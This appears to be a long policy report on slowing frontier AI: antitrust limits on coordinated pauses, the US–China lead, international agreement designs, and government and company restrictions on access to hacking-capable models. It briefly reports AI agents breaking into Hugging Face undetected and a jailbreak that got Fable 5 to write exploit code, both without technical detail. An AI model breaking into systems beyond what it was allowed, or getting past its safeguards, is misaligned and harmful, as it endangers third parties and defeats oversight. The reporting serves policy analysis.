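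The plaintiffs claim that slower progress harms them by making a paid subscription less valuable. They do not allege that the safety fears are fake, and they have little need to after *Professional Engineers*. According to Huamani, they accept that each company may slow down on its own, but call a joint slowdown a "shortcut" that antitrust law forbids. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

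Proving an agreement may be the hardest part. The executives endorsed a direction, but none of them named a model, a limit or a date. Section 1 requires a common commitment, so similar opinions are not enough. Lehane's statement is better evidence, though the companies could have spent those weeks discussing safety standards without discussing delays. The complaint contains no internal documents, but the plaintiffs could demand some if a judge let the case proceed.

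The subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement restrained model development. The companies kept building stronger models after September. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay might appear to result from the agreement, but a company can lawfully choose such a delay on its own. To recover damages, the subscribers would have to estimate how much better their chatbot would have been without the agreement and what the difference was worth. An injunction requires only a threat of harm, so that part of the claim would be easier to prove.

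The most recent press reports on the case are from September, within days of the filing, when no judge had ruled on any part of it.

### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked only for a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The difference is large because many safety conversations would probably be lawful already, whereas Section 1 directly threatens a coordinated slowdown.

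The Trump administration responded by calling the request "moat-digging", meaning that the exemption would protect the companies asking for it from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) similarly called the request a ruse.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubted the companies' sincerity, because they were asking both for more safety regulation and for permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, since an exemption could cover the time before a law takes effect. But the companies would have much less need for an exemption if the law itself set the limits.

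Congress was divided over exempting AI companies from antitrust law. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill at one stage of the negotiations earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law when the subscribers sued in September. Huamani reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law.

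### Lawful routes

Companies that want to slow down have several ways to reduce the legal risk, and most of them stop short of an agreed delay.

| Route | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Each company slows down by its own choice | Rivals may carry on |
| Petitioning government | Companies jointly ask for a law, even one that restricts competition | It does not cover a private slowdown in the meantime |
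| Justice Department review letter | A joint plan that the department says it does not intend to challenge | Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, with lower damages if a court finds a violation | It excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Joint action that the government has approved and supervises | The administration must sponsor it for national defence |
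| Binding statute | A slowdown that applies to every developer it covers | Legislators must pass it |

A company may lawfully watch what its rivals do and match it, as Anthropic promises in its current policy to do in some circumstances, provided it makes no deal with them. Publicly inviting rivals to slow down is riskier, because the FTC has brought cases against companies that invited a competitor to collude, even when nobody accepted.

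OpenAI's charter shows how a company's promise can become an agreement with a competitor. In it, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead thinks a promise merely to stop competing could be a unilateral act. But assistance would probably need the other company's consent, and OpenAI expects to work out the details in "case-by-case agreements".

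Competitors may petition the government together under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), in which the Supreme Court protected a joint lobbying campaign by railways against the trucking industry. That protection should cover the July employees' statement, which asked the US government for help. But an official's support does not make a private agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, even though they said federal officials had known and approved. If the White House Accord on auditors grew into an agreement to delay models, the administration's encouragement would not by itself protect the companies.

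Before starting a project, companies can describe it to the Justice Department and request a review letter, which gives them some assurance by stating the department's present enforcement intentions. A reply often takes months, but in March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days. They could make a similar promise for requests about AI safety.

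The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the authorities, anyone who wins a lawsuit against them gets only actual damages rather than triple damages. The Act could cover joint work on safety tests or ways to monitor agents, but it excludes agreements to limit output, so it does not protect a pause.

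The Defense Production Act could in principle go further. Section 708 lets the government bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement for national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Officials run the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not serve the purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment, and the Energy Department turned to it in 2025 for nuclear fuel.

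Both of those programmes aimed to increase supply, so an agreement to limit it would be a new use. The government could argue that capable, poorly controlled agents threaten critical infrastructure, and cite the attack on Hugging Face as an example. The larger obstacle is political, since the administration would have to sponsor the agreement after rejecting an exemption as a way for companies to shield themselves from competition.

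A statute avoids most of these problems. If the law orders every developer to wait 60 days, those that obey are not conspiring. A state can also impose such a rule. A company that kept its research under the cap in California's SB 27 would be following the legislature's decision, although a private deal to limit research in other ways would still be risky.

### Does the law need to change?

Felstead argues that uncertainty does harm even where cooperation is probably legal. A company's lawyers must consider years of litigation and treble damages, and can reasonably advise against a project that would win in the end. He does not want AI companies to have a general exemption. Instead, he proposes several narrower changes:

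- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review.
- Congress could protect the exchange of safety information, as it did for cyber threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
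- The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with explicit protection for safety research. They withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent.

By June 2026, the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents had asked for protection for safety work. Felstead still thought a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds was the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

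Others think existing law leaves enough room. Evan Miller, of the law firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies (US Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the government should regulate frontier AI directly.

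The case for leaving the law unchanged is convincing for shared findings and common tests, where guidance could settle most of the doubt, but much weaker for an agreed delay. One of the Chamber's own experts pointed out that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies and courts from accepting less competition in exchange for greater safety. Guidance can't overrule the Supreme Court, and it would not have stopped four subscribers from suing. An amendment like Felstead's could remove that risk for a voluntary pause, but a company tempted to race could still refuse to join. A binding statute would protect companies that slow down and could also punish any that refuse.

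## Can a slowdown work if China does not join it?

An American law could make every American developer slow down, but it would not bind developers in China. Suppose US companies took an extra year to reach the next level of capability, while a Chinese company reached it on the original date. The dangerous system would exist just as early, so the delay would have made nobody safer. The United States would also have lost its lead to a state with different aims, along with a cyber and military advantage that might be hard to regain. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that US companies and policymakers feared this outcome. Amodei gives it as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause.

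The new leader might also take fewer precautions. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to break into software.

A slowdown also shrinks the lead of the country that slows down. In the game-theory model described earlier, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. A country that uses up its lead early therefore has less room for caution in the months when mistakes are most dangerous.

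The objection is strongest if Chinese developers are close behind and would keep advancing as fast without American models to learn from. The evidence on both points is mixed.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In May 2026, the US institute CAISI (2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI used a method similar to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The lag is the time since US models first reached the same ability. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

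How far behind V4 appears depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only about two months behind. It scored 96% on one mathematics contest, against 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, against GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI's estimate is more credible because the institute fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and kept some of them secret, so developers could not train on those.

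Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023 on its own index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), but this is a difference in scores, not time. When models are close to the top of a test, several months of progress may add only a few points.

Kimi K3 appeared to change the picture. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as reported in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the eight-month cushion might have collapsed. On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6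 Sol on 19, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

The government institutes found a wider gap in hacking. On 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never took control of the target, while the best US models did so on 20 of them on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

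A comparison made on launch day also favors the newest model. In August, the AI Futures Project still put the American lead at four to eight months. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Four to eight months seems the most reasonable estimate of the US lead over China in general ability, and the lead in hacking seems longer. CAISI and Epoch AI can compare only the models they can test, and the leading US companies have withheld some of their strongest ones, so the real lead may be longer than the published figures.

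### How much delay can a lead buy?

Suppose US developers are six months ahead and drop to half speed. If Chinese developers work independently and keep to full speed, they gain half a month on the US developers every month and catch up after 12 months. The US developers make only six months' worth of progress in that year, so the slowdown has delayed the frontier by six months.

Now suppose that half of the Chinese developers' progress comes from copying American work, and that copying slows in step with the Americans. Each month, the Chinese developers' own research still adds half a month of progress, but copying adds only a quarter. They gain a quarter of a month on the leaders every month, so they need 24 months to catch up. The slowdown then produces a delay of 12 months.

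| US lead | Time until caught at half speed, no copying | Time until caught at half speed, half copied |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

In general, if the lead is L months, the leaders run at a fraction s of full speed, and a share c of the followers' progress comes from copying, the followers catch up after L/((1−c)(1−s)) months. The delay gained by then is L/(1−c) months, which does not depend on s, so stopping completely gains the same total delay as slowing slightly. The more the leaders slow down, the sooner the followers catch up.

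The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US developers halted. If the US lead is six months, this implies that half of Chinese progress comes from copying. The share would be two-thirds with a four-month lead and one-third with an eight-month lead. These shares are no more certain than the one-year estimate, which is the group's own guess.

In this example, there is a limit to what the United States could achieve alone. Amodei hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two. With a six-month lead, gaining a year is possible only if copying accounts for at least half of Chinese progress, and gaining two years only if it accounts for at least three-quarters.

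The real figures could be better or worse. A slowdown in the United States would take a while to reach followers, because they can go on copying what the leaders have already built. Chinese developers might also speed up as their own models took over more of the research. But they have fewer advanced chips, so the assumption that they can match the leaders' full speed may be generous.

A government could also slow down only while it kept its lead. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US adjust its limits, loosening them if China accelerates and tightening them if China adopts similar rules. That would protect the lead better than a fixed slowdown, but officials would need to know how large the lead was. In 2026, published estimates ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months, and a government that relied on the wrong one could speed up far too early or too late.

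### Would slowing American models slow Chinese ones?

The AI Futures Project argues that much of China's progress depends on American progress. Chinese companies distil American models, meaning they train their own models on the outputs, and they use algorithms that Americans discovered. If US companies built weaker models for a while, others would have less to distil or steal.

The risk of theft strengthens the case for a slowdown even if China does not join it. US companies cannot yet keep out state-backed hackers, so if one raced to build a superhuman model, China might steal it almost immediately. If US developers slowed down and spent the time on security, the US lead at the most dangerous level of capability could be larger than if they had raced.

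However, Chinese companies that follow American developers may innovate on their own, especially if American models stop improving. The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese-made processors, and Fortune (2026) reported that the model matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February. This is good evidence that Chinese companies depend less on American chips than they used to, but it doesn't show where Meituan's ideas or training data came from.

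China also has many developers that might make a breakthrough. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading developers in America and a changing group of dozens in China. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators broadly agree that tighter American controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. A long American slowdown might have a similar effect. If the share of the followers' progress that comes from copying fell from half to a quarter, the followers in the six-month example would catch up after 16 months instead of 24.

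Copying therefore makes a short slowdown less risky than the objection implies, though it probably offers less protection the longer the slowdown lasts. The United States seems able to accept a delay of a few months on its own, but a delay of several years would need China's cooperation.

### What have the two governments agreed?

US and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The effort restarted in May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University noted that the subject was now handled mainly by the two countries' trade negotiators. It helps that they meet often, but they have to discuss AI safety alongside tariffs and export controls.

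China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the negotiating teams had discussed AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The visit led the governments to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agree to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

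The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, the Chinese government might have mistaken it for an attack by the US government. But the US government can only report incidents it knows about, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its agents were doing.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

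Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a broader agreement on safety, but Bessent gave details only of the military part.

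Trump and Xi remained far apart on regulation. Xi called for the two countries to address the risks of AI together, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

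None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI, but they give officials a place to discuss such a limit. Xi's public position makes it harder to assume that China would refuse, although the country that is behind gives up little by agreeing to coordinate.

### Three designs for an international agreement

The AI Futures Project set out a detailed agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published shortly before its August proposals for the United States. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a stricter one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Amodei's third step is a diplomatic goal, with no draft agreement yet.

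| | Plan A | MIRI's draft | Amodei's third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits** | Development continues at a pace that depends on risk, and developers publish all AI research | No training run above 10^24 operations, and no research that leads towards superintelligence | A slower pace but no pause, with no figure attached |
| **Parties** | The United States and China, then others | A coalition led by the United States and China | The United States and other democracies, with authoritarian governments |
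| **Checks** | Auditors inside companies and devices that monitor chips | Registered chips in monitored sites, inspections and oversight of researchers | Still to be designed |
| **Answer to a breach** | "Mutually assured compute destruction" | Sanctions at first, and sabotage or force as a last resort | No specific penalty, but export controls stay in place throughout |

Plan A would let development continue. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement of this kind could gain years and perhaps decades, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone. The plan's publication rule extends the group's domestic proposal from safety research to all AI research, which would give American algorithms to Chinese developers. That is easier to accept if the agreement restrains both countries, and the United States would lose less if Chinese companies would have stolen the algorithms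 anyway.

Plan A includes a threat to destroy computing power because a long agreement would build up a stock of unused chips. A country that broke the agreement could expect to lose the chips it hoped to use. But the threat is risky when the evidence of a breach is uncertain, because a false alarm could start the conflict that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Preparation would make Plan A much less disruptive. With the right equipment already in data centres, inspectors could confirm that chips were only running finished models. If a crisis forced the two countries to act before that equipment was installed, the AI Futures Project thinks each might have to switch off most of its advanced chips for a time.

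MIRI's draft amounts to a pause at the frontier. It would limit training to 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the threshold that California's law uses to define a frontier model. That limit would have ruled out every leading Chinese model of 2025 for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, since each took at least 3.4 × 10^24 operations. The draft would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At the rate used in the earlier example of a 100-day training run, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit.

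This design depends on the ban on research. If algorithms improve fivefold each year, as assumed earlier, a training run of 10^24 operations could match today's run of 10^26 in just under three years. But governments would find ideas much harder to police than chips, and the ban would cover work that many researchers consider ordinary computer science. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

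Amodei's third step is the closest to what the two governments are already doing, and he has welcomed the incident channel. Its weakness is that China would have to slow down from second place, because Amodei wants it to cooperate on safety while the US continues to withhold the best chips. China might still accept if it feared an accident enough. Otherwise, the US would probably have to offer something in return, most obviously looser chip controls. Loosening them would shorten the lead that a US slowdown would depend on if the agreement failed.

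### What can arms control teach?

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union made their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles. It froze the number of launchers, partly because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,618. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had already begun to fit three warheads to some missiles, and the Soviet Union soon deployed a missile that could carry ten. Both countries kept to the freeze on launchers while adding thousands of warheads.

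An AI agreement that capped only chips or training runs, which inspectors can easily count, would push both countries to compete by searching for better algorithms, which are harder to track. Later nuclear treaties counted warheads as well as launchers, and an AI agreement would similarly need to measure what models can do as well as the computing power used to train them.

An AI agreement could probably survive less cheating than a nuclear arms treaty. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. If one of them had secretly deployed 50 more, it would have gained about 3%, and the other could still have retaliated with overwhelming force. Extra warheads also don't help a country build better ones. A secret AI project might start just as small, but its models could speed up its research, so a minor violation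 could grow into a decisive lead. Sanctions that take a year to hurt might then come too late, which helps explain why both detailed designs include a threat to the chips themselves.

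## What does restricting access to the strongest models do to the race?

A company or government can restrict access to a model without agreement from rivals or China. Anthropic did so alone in April 2026, and the US government did in a single evening that June. These restrictions determine who may use a finished model, but they do not directly limit how quickly its developer builds the next one.

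### How developers restrict access

Developers combine several methods:

- Identity checks confirm who a customer is and what work they do.
- Approved-user programmes give customers who pass those checks a model that refuses fewer requests.
- Separate versions put different safeguards on the same model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has much stricter classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.
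- Staged release opens a model to selected users first and to everyone later.
- Internal-only use keeps a model for the developer's own staff.

The strictest limits concern hacking, because people need the same skill to find a software flaw whether they want to repair it or exploit it. The table compares the levels described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with those that Claw Times reported for OpenAI in May.

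| User | Anthropic, since October 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Can review and patch code, but classifiers may block malware analysis or attempts to prove that a flaw is exploitable | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards |
| Verified defenders | "Defense Access": the strongest models with fewer blocks, open to individuals | GPT-5.5 with safeguards adjusted for work such as malware analysis |
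| Vetted teams | "Red Team Access": a higher level, for organisations only | GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with simulated attacks |
| Most closely vetted organisations | "Specialized Access": Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government | No separate level |

Anthropic asks applicants to prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm they meet its security rules. It may refuse an organisation whose main business is not defensive security, or one whose government could force it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

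### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It made this decision itself, based on its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The software's maintainers had already patched both, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

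Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in sectors such as power, water and health care (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). By then, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026).

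OpenAI soon took a similar approach, limiting its latest cybersecurity model to selected partners in April, TPI Media Group reported. Altman then dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", but within days OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted teams (Machine Herald (2026)). The public had no access to a Mythos-class model until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

### The June executive order

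President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a similar policy because he feared it would dull America's technological edge (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires nothing of developers before a release. It told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which a developer could do three things:

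1. Ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, decides this using classified tests of hacking ability.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. Choose those partners together with the government.

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Agencies finished the framework by early August, but the White House did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define which of them are advanced enough to qualify. It therefore leaves out Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies the government had not briefed would know too little about the framework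 to join. Secrecy also makes the framework less useful for curbing the race, because rules can't reassure a developer that doesn't know what they require of its rivals.

In practice the government may be stricter than the order suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he does not name.

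### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to compel Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off every customer.

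The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The White House was reportedly also worried about China's access (RANE (2026)).

The evidence for the order looks weak, although most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the suspension denied attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern.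 Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

The two sides had no agreed way to judge whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify a recall. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion.

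The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless coding work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important models, along with staff and computing power for testing.

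Defenders lost access too. More than 50 security leaders signed a letter warning that the controls would limit their industry's ability to find and fix flaws, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Meanwhile, rivals kept selling their models, and OpenAI was preparing to launch a direct competitor.

### GPT-5.6

That competitor, GPT-5.6, soon faced limits too, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 partners were to have access when the preview began on 26 June, and Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz (2026)).

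The officials cited security, and OpenAI's own tests gave them some grounds. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking test while producing a third as much text. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

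The preview also restricted access to the two cheaper models. One of them, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Ordinary customers could already buy GPT-5.5, so for them the restriction on Terra mostly delayed a price cut.

Automated Home dates the broad launch to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fable 5 had returned on 1 July, so Anthropic could sell its best public model for eight days before most customers could buy OpenAI's. The government had disrupted both leading developers' launches within a month, and each developer had briefly gained from the other's disruption.

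### Secret weaknesses in encryption

In December, the restrictions covered knowledge that models had produced. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that they named no affected algorithm, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

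The companies announced no end date for the secrecy. In the first half of 2027, they plan to move their own systems to newer encryption that does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic did publish a theoretical attack on the newer encryption that week, and independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*).

Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to stop the research. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA of faster progress than expected, and that the administration asked them to pause this work. He could not establish whether all three did so. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes asking for a pause. Secrecy gives defenders time to change their systems, but only until someone else finds the same mathematics. The companies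 point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

### Does a delayed launch weaken the incentive to race?

Companies race partly to gain a period when no one else sells a model as good as theirs. A delay that applies equally to everyone does not shorten that period. If one company finishes a model two months before its rival and the law delays each release by 30 days, the first company still reaches the market two months ahead. A restriction reduces the reward for being first only if it lasts until a rival has caught up or restricts the leader more than its rivals.

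Anthropic lost much of that reward in 2026. OpenAI previewed a model with similar hacking ability 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the public could use a Mythos-class model from Anthropic for only about three of those days. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing alone scored one point more than slowing down together. An access rule that cut the score for racing alone by more than one point would turn the game into a stag hunt, where trust between rivals can be enough for both to slow down.

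But a company can only plan around a rule it knows about in advance. The Fable order came three days after launch, and the GPT-5.6 request came shortly before launch. Such surprises harm developers but give them little reason to train their next models more slowly.

A restricted model can still be valuable to its owner. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, four to five times the launch price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

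Rivals can also exploit one another's caution. In early September, OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to trusted testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, meanwhile, released updated models that interrupted medical and biology questions 85% less often (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Anthropic's change was not necessarily careless, since some of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary. But both companies were preparing to sell shares, which gave each a commercial reason to refuse fewer requests than the other.

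The benefit to defenders is easier to see. Kimi K3, released in July, never took control of a target in the government institutes' test of real flaws. Glasswing members therefore seem to have had at least three months' head start on attackers who relied on open-weight models. That time is hard to use well, because finding flaws is quicker than fixing them. Three security organisations wrote in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Wide access to a somewhat weaker model can also help defenders. CyberScoop reported that a security product based on Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, had helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

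### Who receives the strongest models?

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American companies, which could secure their products before smaller competitors had the same help. Starting with them made sense because so many people depend on their software. But the list also included Google, which competes with Anthropic to build frontier models. Banks and software companies that weren't on the list had to apply to Anthropic and wait.

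Access has widened since then. In April, Mythos Preview was open to about 50 organisations. By October, an individual security researcher with a paid plan could apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.1. The top level is still more restricted, and the government takes part in reviewing applicants, so it has some say over which foreign companies can defend themselves with the best tools.

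The August framework may also favour large developers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers complained after the government discussed the framework with the industry's major companies. A developer that knows how officials will test its model can prepare for a quick review and may avoid weeks of delay.

The secret work on encryption concentrates power even further. Two companies and some government officials know where widely used encryption is weak, and everyone else has to trust them not to exploit it. Publishing the methods could be dangerous, so secrecy may well be the best choice available, but it gives the leading developers knowledge that most governments lack.

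### What happens to the models that developers keep?

A developer can use a model in its own research before releasing it to the public. METR's report on Anthropic's October research includes a chart of when most employees could first use each internal model. Brinton's LessWrong post *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* uses the chart to compare those models with the best one Anthropic had made public. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For comparison, GPT-4.5 and o3 are 12 points apart. Counting the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable raises the average to 5.4, because the suspension set back the public models but not the internal ones.

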